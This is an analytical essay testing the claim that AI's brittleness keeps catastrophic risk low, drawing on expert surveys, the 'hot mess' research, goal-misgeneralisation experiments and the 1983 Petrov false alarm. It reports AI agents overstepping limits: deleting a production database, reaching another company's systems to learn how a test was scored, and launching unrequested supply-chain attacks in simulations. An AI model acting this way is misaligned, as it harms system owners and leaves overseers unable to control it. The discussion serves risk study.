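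Replit's agent fits the practitioner's picture of a clumsy system that breaks things. The actions of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had greater consequences but don't fit that picture well, so practitioners who treat every accident as a sign of incompetence will misread the more serious ones. The expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues classified even Replit's deleted database differently, as an example of an AI pursuing its own goal against a human one, reasoning that the agent was presumably completing some item on its own list.

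### A stronger model that overstepped more often

If accidents came mainly from incompetence, better models would have fewer of them. The newest models did break fewer rules than their predecessors on tau-bench, the simulated customer-service test, but AISI found the reverse in a different setting. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of the task.

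These rates combine two quantities:

completed attacks = share of runs in which the model starts one × share of those it finishes

The two completion rates don't show how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from willingness to overstep. If both models had started an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have finished about a fifth of its attacks and Astra nearly all of them, so the whole difference would come from skill. If both had instead finished every attack they started, Astra would have been more than four times as willing to overstep. Skill probably accounts for at least part of the gap, because Sol also failed every run on AISI's hardest simulated network, while Astra solved it in every completed run.

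To the extent that skill explains the difference, the comparison supports one part of the brittleness argument, because Sol's failures prevented harm that its behaviour would otherwise have caused. But this protection lasted only until the next generation of models, so the comparison doesn't support premise 2, the claim that more capable successors will stay brittle. People who watched Sol might have attributed its low rate to good behaviour, when poor ability was part of the reason.

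The result is limited because AISI had switched off the cyberattack filters that users of OpenAI's public product would face, and it compared only two models from one company. It does not show that greater capability always makes agents overstep more. An airline's refund policy is explicit, and developers can train a model on thousands of examples of following it, whereas the boundaries of a hacking exercise are harder to specify. A model trained to succeed at such exercises has also learned to get past obstacles. Whether it treats a boundary as another obstacle depends on its goals as much as its skill, and goal misgeneralisation is one possible reason it would.

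### The missing steps between accident and catastrophe

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), sets out what would have to happen for an accident to lead to an existential outcome. A hazardous process has real effects, these spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, the result is a civilisation-scale disaster, and humanity fails to recover. The steps can overlap or happen in another order, but each needs its own evidence. Proof that agents can break into a company supports the early steps but provides little evidence for the later ones.

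On this scheme, Replit's agent caused a real effect that did not spread, and Lemkin recovered from it. The Hugging Face attack spread among hundreds of agents, but not through society. An argument for extinction has to explain much more. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many different places and circumstances, so some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. A practitioner can reasonably ask anyone who cites these incidents as evidence of extinction risk to explain the later steps.

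Some of those steps may need no AI at all. If people have already built a system that can kill millions within an hour, a faulty program only has to start it. This is why Marcus and Richards et al. both include nuclear weapons in their arguments.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were exceptionally bad, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told the BBC in 2013 that the computer had rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

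The detector was simple by modern standards. Its error was a clear case of distribution shift, because the sun, clouds and satellites had lined up in a way its designers had not allowed for. It was also far too confident. But it could not have killed anyone without conditions that people had created: missiles ready to fire, a plan to launch them on warning of an attack, only minutes to decide, and leaders who believed a surprise attack was possible. If the Soviet Union had launched, American retaliation would have killed more people.

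Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was never completely sure. He also thought that his colleagues, trained as soldiers to follow orders, would have passed the alarm on. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and his distrust of the machine, which practitioners acquire from seeing systems fail, served as a safeguard.

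It is less certain that he prevented a war. He could not launch anything himself. His report would have gone to superiors who could also see that the radar was blank, and the final decision belonged to the country's leaders. The layers of human judgement can be put into a rough formula:

chance of accidental war per year = chance of a serious false alarm × chance that each check in turn fails

In the following illustration, there is a 10% chance of a serious false alarm each year. A duty officer passes on half of these alarms, and leaders act on 5% of those they receive.

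| Arrangement | Chance of accidental war per year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and leaders both check | 0.25% | 12% |
| Only leaders check | 0.5% | 22% |
| Nobody checks, and the detector is ten times more reliable | 1% | 39% |
| Nobody checks | 10% | 99% |

Even a detector that gives a tenth as many false alarms is more dangerous without people checking its alarms than the original is with them. The checks matter so much because real attacks are rare. If the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and neither detector ever misses one, about 99% of the original detector's alarms are false, as are about 91% of the improved detector's.

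The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. They might not if the officer reads a summary from the model that raised the alarm, or if leaders ask a second copy of that model for advice. A long record of good performance can also reduce the distrust that made Petrov hesitate. A detector improved from one false alarm every ten years to one every hundred would look perfect for most of an officer's career, so he would be less likely to question a false alarm when one came.

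The 1983 case therefore refutes a strong form of premise 3, because an incompetent machine can trigger a catastrophe if it has enough access to weapons and people defer to it. A weaker form survives, because someone still has to build the dangerous arrangement, connect the faulty system to it and remove the checks. Practitioners can argue that governments won't do that with a technology that fails so visibly.

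### How likely specialists think such failures are

The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough idea of what people who study AI risk expect. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they said they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The forecasts covered a five-year period.

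One of the 24 risks was "lack of capability or robustness", defined as a failure to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. This is close to brittleness, and 127 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in it. The panel did not rank it among the five most severe risks. Even if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the dangers, the panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but put only five above 10%. Lack of capability or robustness was not one of those five, so its average rating in that scenario was between 5% and about 10%. The panel expected every risk to cause worse harm without such efforts.

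That figure is high for anyone who thinks unreliable systems are harmless, but the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A faulty trading or payments system could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, and a million deaths is far short of a large share of humanity. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those estimates covered AI as a whole, so the part due to unreliability would be smaller.

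The averages may also exaggerate what a typical specialist believes. If nine people say 1% and one says 60%, the average is 6.9%. Participants could nominate themselves, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists in a subject tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do.

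The ranking may be more useful than the percentages. "Dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, weapons design and cyberattack, came first, with a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody took extra precautions. The panel seems to have feared competent systems more than incompetent ones, the opposite of what Richards and colleagues claim about accidental deaths. But the survey's definition of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm from a failure in the AI system, so some of the panel's concern about accidents may be counted in that category.

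One expert participant wrote that catastrophe remains possible if brittle components support critical infrastructure or defence systems "without fallback mechanisms". Testing and human oversight would limit most harms to minor or substantial ones. The estimate therefore depends on how people deploy the systems, as the outcome did in 1983.

### Containing the failures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, expect people to deploy unreliable AI systems cautiously. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while institutions adapted. They think the same gradual change will happen even with AI far more advanced than today's.

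Their evidence on access comes from settings where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, largely because nobody can anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. A car can't learn from millions of crashes, so developers could expand testing only as quickly as safety allowed. On this view, unreliable systems do limited damage because organisations keep them away from important decisions.

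Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risk, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm instead of trying to prevent every failure. They also favour the computer security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Replit's separation of databases is an example. Regulators took a similar approach after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. They introduced circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall, which limits the harm even if the trading programs have not improved.

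Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports low risk better than brittleness alone, because it explains why unreliable systems would not get dangerous access. It also fits the case of the deleted database well. But it has three weaknesses when applied to catastrophe. The first is that they describe what they consider the median outcome and don't assign probabilities, and a catastrophe is by definition far from the median. Even if 95% of governments handled AI cautiously, one of the others could still connect AI to its missiles.

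Regulators also introduced the circuit breakers after a crash that the market recovered from within the day. People can learn from failures this way only if the first serious one is survivable. Aviation and finance have had thousands of smaller accidents to learn from, but nuclear warning systems have had very few, and a false alarm that someone catches may stay secret for years. The public did not hear about Petrov until the 1990s.

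Slow adoption limits only the access that people choose to give, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents, which reached its systems from a test environment in another company. Limits on access work well for an unskilled agent because it stays roughly where its operator puts it, but a skilled one may find gaps that the operator missed. Better models therefore need stronger barriers around them, even though they make fewer clumsy mistakes. Least privilege remains useful, since every obstacle makes a breach harder, but engineers would have to enforce it against the agent instead of only configuring it.

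Accidents could also contribute to a gradual, permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions handing over more and more decisions until people have no realistic way to take them back. Failures give people a reason to resume control only if someone notices them. A hospital or ministry that dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work might keep a mediocre system for years because it could no longer operate without it. This dependence would be a catastrophe only if it were permanent and nearly universal, and institutions that had kept their staff could show others how to do the work again.

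## Incoherent failure and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A mediocre system that people rely on too heavily to switch off may keep making mistakes for years, and those mistakes can differ in kind. An agent's actions may serve no goal, as when a delivery robot leaves each parcel in a different wrong street. An agent may also skilfully pursue a goal that nobody intended, as when a robot takes every parcel, quickly and undamaged, to the customer's previous address.

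Only aimless failure supports the brittleness argument directly. A catastrophe would presumably take many steps that build on one another, and an agent that fails aimlessly would not get far through them. The robot that always goes to the old address has all the skill a delivery requires, so its failures are not evidence for premise 3, the claim that a catastrophe requires a competence that brittle systems lack. A practitioner who counts failed deliveries will record the same number for both robots, so the count does not show which kind of failure each one has.

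### The hot mess hypothesis

Machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then at Google Brain, proposed that AI systems will become more aimless as they become more intelligent. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI with slightly wrong goals would overthrow humanity to achieve them. This fear depends on the AI being "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does.

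He doubted that assumption partly because people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans. Language models that misbehave also rarely seem to be pursuing a clear alternative goal. Their behavior often depends on small details of the wording or on the random seed. More generally, he argued, acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very tight constraint on a system, and it gets harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. He called this hypothesis the hot mess theory of intelligence. If it is right, premise 2 (that more capable successors will stay brittle) is true in a strong form, because this kind of brittleness would get worse as systems become more capable.

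Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances, who all had or were working towards a PhD. Some of them drew up a list of 60 entities: machine learning models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single consistent set of goals. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

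He called this a pilot experiment and acknowledged its weaknesses. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. People may also mistake a plan they can't follow for incoherence. For example, a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

Another caveat, more important for catastrophe, is his suggestion that the capability an agent applies to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective, so a system could become more dangerous even as it becomes less coherent.

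A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, objects that the essay's argument works only if a powerful agent has to be more coherent than its victims to harm them. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, also on LessWrong, suggests asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. Humans have driven many species to extinction without any consistent plan to do so, which supports both objections.

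### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey's opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the researchers, and the machine learning conference ICLR accepted the paper. The team gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

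Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. Error incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from variance.

An invented example uses the formula the team applied to programming. Two models try to repair the same software, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. Both models fail 40% of the tests on average. One model is consistent, passing the same six tests and failing the same four on every attempt. The other is erratic, passing each test on 60% of its attempts, so the set of tests it fails varies.

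| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Erratic | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |

The consistent model fails the same four tests out of ten every time, which gives it an average bias² of 0.4 and no variance. The erratic model's average result on each test is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of a pass, so its bias² is 0.4², or 0.16. Its variance on each test is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The two models have the same average score, so that score alone can't distinguish them.

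The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software repairs, and questions about an AI's attitude to things like being switched off. For the multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gave to each option. Other versions gave similar results.

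### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, the models' errors were more incoherent where they had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. In one extreme case, when asked a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared each model's attempts at the same question, separating those with reasoning longer than the median from those with shorter reasoning. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the incoherence, since a model whose reasoning has gone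 wrong may both reason for longer and give unpredictable answers.

Developers can also use a setting to give a model a larger allowance for reasoning. This, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models with a larger allowance are better at going back and correcting themselves, though the companies don't publish how the setting works.

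Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent the errors were. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were more incoherent, because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

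Hägele and colleagues also built a toy version of a goal-seeking AI. They trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own. The larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. They conclude that these networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. However, a simple mathematical task with only one possible goal is very different from operating freely on the internet as an agent.

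Combining several answers reduced error incoherence, as theory predicts. Averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32 reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size and left bias unchanged. For a model with a bias² of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.06 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.22, so error incoherence would fall from 60% to 27%.

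This result counts against the hope that incoherence will keep people safe, because voting can remove scattered errors, as it did in the million-step puzzle. But Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again.

### Industrial accidents

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to consistently pursue a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. Their blog post describes an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

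The prediction partly supports the brittleness argument. It implies that a deliberate AI takeover is less likely, especially since a takeover would require long and difficult tasks, where the prediction applies most. It does not imply that accidents are less likely or less serious, because an incoherent system in control of a reactor can do as much damage as a hostile one.

It also has an important exception. The team divides bias into two parts: how far a model's behaviour departs from the goal it was trained on, and how far that goal departs from what its designers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their experiments because multiple-choice questions have right answers. The team worries that this part would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model gets better at whatever its training rewarded. For example, a company that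 rewards an agent for closing customer complaints might get one that closes them efficiently without solving anything, and a more capable agent would fail in this way more consistently.

### The critique and the revised claims

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, mainly criticizes the paper's measure, error incoherence. This is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, and it doesn't reflect how often the model fails. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever fails, but it counts as almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

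The objection is even stronger under the formula for programming tasks. If a model passes each test with probability p, independently on every attempt, then:

error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

Such a model's error incoherence equals its success rate. When the erratic model improves from passing 60% of tests to 99%, its error incoherence rises from 60% to 99%, while its error falls from 0.40 to 0.01. The rise in error incoherence here means that the model has become less brittle.

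The measure also compares separate attempts and doesn't record whether the steps within one attempt fit together. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs. If each completed attack counts as an error of 1 and every other run as 0, the error is 0.292 and the variance is 0.292 × 0.708, or 0.207. Error incoherence is then 71%, which would suggest that the failures are mostly incoherent. Yet in every run counted as an error, the model completed a multi-step attack. It makes little difference to a victim that the same model would not have completed the attack in most other runs.

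Bias is an equally poor guide to goals, because a high bias shows only that a system goes wrong in the same way each time. The post points out that the smallest networks in the bowl experiment had a high bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they preferred a different destination. Many ordinary failures also come from a lack of ability. GPT-5 failed about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon on every attempt, and a missing skill explains this at least as well as an unwanted goal.

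The post also accuses the team of emphasising the results that suited them. By its count, error incoherence stayed level or fell in most comparisons of smaller models with larger ones. For Gemma 3, it fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model produces one step after another and has no built-in tendency to pursue a goal, and that systems that consistently pursue a fixed goal are an extremely small share of all possible systems. The post replies that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. This reply seems right because AI companies deliberately train agents to complete long tasks, so the share of possible systems that could do so is weak evidence about the systems companies will build.

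A researcher on the team accepted part of the criticism in a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The researcher agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised both texts. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence".

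In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues changed their description of the results from "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence". They replaced the claim that "scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with the narrower claim that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. They also added that the method needs tasks with well-defined answers, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. If a model behaved well throughout testing while concealing another aim, there would be no errors to classify.

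The team still defends the link between length and incoherent errors, which they call their most robust finding, and still expects industrial accidents. The finding about length should stand despite the critique, since it appeared in every setting they tried. But they did the research in mid-2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks. If long tasks made agents' errors more scattered without making success rarer, that would not prevent a catastrophe.

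### The agent that ran past the coin

Hägele and colleagues mostly tested models on the kinds of task their developers had prepared them for. In a new setting, a system can fail in nearly the same way each time. This happens in goal misgeneralisation, where the system keeps its skills but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

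The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, so it could not just memorise a route. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as collecting the coin in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

The researchers checked this explanation by making the end wall passable. If the agent had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there. All 114 times it reached the wall, it walked straight through and kept going right.

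The agent also had a separate component that estimated future reward, which guided its training. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and showing it a coin made no discernible difference. So the component that chose actions moved the agent right, while the other assigned high value to the wall, and neither was aimed at the coin. An agent can evidently pursue a wrong goal competently without having a single, consistent goal inside it.

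Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different way of scoring. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. This might look like a skilled agent that had become unreliable. But a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers attribute the extra 3.63 percentage points to better avoidance of obstacles, and they observed their agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. (They were promoting their company's own remedy, which raised the figure to 71.70%.)

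The agent could still play, but its success rate no longer reflected its skill because the task now rewarded something it had never learned to seek. A practitioner who saw only the 59% could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had forgotten how to play.

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

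In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to seek keys for their own sake. Some researchers worry that advanced AI might come to seek money or computing power in a similar way, because both are useful for so many tasks.

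### Brittle goals and brittle skills

Distribution shift can damage a system's skills, its goals or both, but the brittleness argument usually treats these as one kind of failure. In the coin experiment, the CoinRun agent kept its skills after the shift but pursued the wrong goal. Practitioners usually notice only that the system no longer does what they want, which is true in either case.

Langosco and colleagues think brittle goals may be more dangerous than brittle skills. An agent that loses its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can bring about outcomes that an incompetent agent could never reach. This is a serious objection to premise 3, because it means a long record of unwanted behaviour doesn't show a lack of competence.

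The experiment does not show that such failures will be common or severe. The researchers designed their games to leave the intended goal ambiguous, and the agents could not act outside the games. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the coin less often than a player who could not see it would have, so the coin was still part of its goal to some degree.

More varied training data can correct an agent's goals as well as its skills. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent version of the experiment in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth.

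But the researchers knew what to vary because they had chosen the ambiguity. The developers of a general-purpose agent would have to guess which of the many coincidences in its training had shaped its goals. Engineers can also spot a missing skill in testing, because the agent fails whenever a task requires it, but they can't see a brittle goal as long as it leads to the same behaviour as the intended one.

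Sohl-Dickstein also sees an advantage in incoherence, because aimless behaviour is obvious at every stage of development, while a consistent system with slightly wrong goals may seem cooperative until the difference starts to matter. This gives some support to practitioners who say they would notice trouble coming, but only if the trouble is aimless behaviour.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed both incoherent failure and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Many individual attempts failed, but hundreds of agents worked towards the same unauthorised end, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Their behaviour is hard to describe as aimless. It doesn't establish goal misgeneralisation either, because the agents influenced one another by sharing messages, and training may have rewarded high scores directly. If it did, the agents learned well what the developers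 had mistakenly rewarded.

### Telling the failures apart

To find out which kind of failure dominates in more capable agents, researchers would need to record how often an agent fails and what it achieves when it does. They could give it the same task many times and compare the unwanted outcomes. If the outcomes vary widely and the steps that led to them are unconnected, the agent's failures are incoherent. If the agent keeps reaching the same outcome, it either lacks a skill or is pursuing an unintended goal.

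Researchers can separate those two explanations by changing the agent's surroundings, as with the passable wall in CoinRun. Suppose an agent told to use only a company's test database keeps opening the live one. In a simulation, researchers could block the route it takes. An agent that had merely confused the two databases would probably stop or fail, whereas one pursuing the live data would look for another way in. If an agent persists and adapts across different obstacles, that is evidence that it has a goal and is competent to pursue it.

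Langosco and colleagues tried a formal version of this test, which compares how well two explanations predict a system's moves: that it is pursuing some goal, or that it is only reacting to what is in front of it. On simulated paths through a grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour when the system moved skilfully to the wrong place, and only 7% when the system had lost its skill. The calculation requires a list of every possible goal, which is easy to write for a small grid but quickly becomes impractical for a large environment.

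The results would also have to cover conditions that the hot mess experiments left out, especially unfamiliar settings and badly chosen rewards. Researchers would need to report the absolute amounts of bias and variance, since their ratio can rise while both fall. They would also need to examine whole runs, because an agent that pursues a different unwanted goal to the end in each run is erratic only between runs.

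Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, which would count against his hypothesis, people should worry more about AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal. The brittleness argument would be stronger if agents became more capable at short tasks while their unwanted actions continued to cancel one another out, even within a single run. Agents are completing steadily longer software tasks, which is some evidence against that pattern, since an agent can't finish a day's work if its actions keep undoing each other. But this shows only that agents can consistently pursue goals their developers trained them to reach, not how they would behave when pursuing other goals.

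## What practitioners' experience is evidence of

Few practitioners have run experiments like these. They mostly judge AI by the failures they see at work, and some infer that the risk of catastrophe is low. Ng relayed the claim that a large, quiet majority of the field does not share the fear of extinction. Surveys can test that claim, but they reveal less about how many people accept the brittleness argument. Even a large majority could be wrong, so it also matters what practitioners' experience qualifies them to judge.

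### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several of these concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives each group's average for six of the statements:

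| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers | Share of all respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 | 37% |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 | 35% |
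| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 | 27% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 | 77% |

Industry respondents were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were probably only 14 of them. Sixteen per cent of 111 would be about 18 people, but the published percentages fit a group of 86 people with 14 in industry, and every industry average is a whole number divided by 14. If one of those 14 had answered 1 instead of 5, the industry average would have dropped by 0.29, nearly closing the gap with academia. One answer could not close the much wider gap between these two groups and the safety researchers. But by the same calculation, only about seven safety researchers answered, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

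These results don't support the idea of a quiet majority. Only 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is real but other people exaggerate it.

None of the nine statements mentions unreliability, so the survey doesn't measure how many respondents accept the brittleness argument. The nearest statements are that AGI is too far away to worry about and that existing methods can produce it. An engineer might doubt existing methods because models break on new data, or because they seem to lack some essential ability. Industry respondents' average agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about was slightly below the neutral 3 and lower than the academics'. Industry respondents agreed more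 readily that future AIs will be tools without goals, but this reason for feeling safe is different from brittleness because it would apply equally to a tool that never failed.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Scepticism may also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. And the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily blame their worry on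 ignorance of engineering.

### Answers in researchers' own words

Open questions let people bring up brittleness unprompted. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) sorted 74 machine learning researchers' accounts of what people misunderstand when they worry about AI. Three of the categories seemed to her to express a single view. In her paraphrase, the best systems can do little beyond the impressive examples the public sees, often fail on slight variations of a task, and need every problem to be specified very well, so human-level AI must be extremely far away.

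This combined view is closer to the brittleness argument than anything in Field's survey, because it is an inference from observed fragility to a long delay. Grace presented it as a guess at what the respondents meant. She also suspected that many of them had misunderstood the disagreement, since someone can worry now about a danger they expect in several decades.

The respondents' description of AI was fair in 2017 but is now out of date. AI agents now handle loosely worded customer requests and repair unfamiliar software, though they often fail. Anyone who draws the same conclusion in 2026 needs newer evidence for it.

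In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI. *AI Risk Discussions website* introduces the results, which Maheen Shermohammed analysed. Of the 97, 30 said at some point that AI able to do every human job would never exist, though nine of them also said the opposite. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. So at most 31% of the interviewees ruled out such AI because of the limits of existing systems, and probably fewer did.

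Gates also presented interviewees with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 accepted it, while 40 never did. Common objections were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work and that tests would catch faults before release. Unreliability was not a common objection, but Gates had asked them to assume a highly intelligent system, so they had little reason to raise it. Field took the nine survey statements from the leading objections in 42 of these interviews, which may be why the statements don't mention brittleness either.

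The objection about testing is also a problem for the brittleness argument. It assumes engineers will find serious faults in time, but practitioners who complain of silent failures say engineers often don't.

The interviews are a weak guide to what practitioners think. The interviewees included 38 PhD students and only three people whose job title was software engineer. Gates has said that the response rate was very low and biased the sample. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

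The largest of these surveys is AAAI (2025), by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That fits Field's survey, in which 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, and it is good evidence that doubts about present methods are widespread. But most of the AAAI respondents were academics, and only 19% came from companies, as van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

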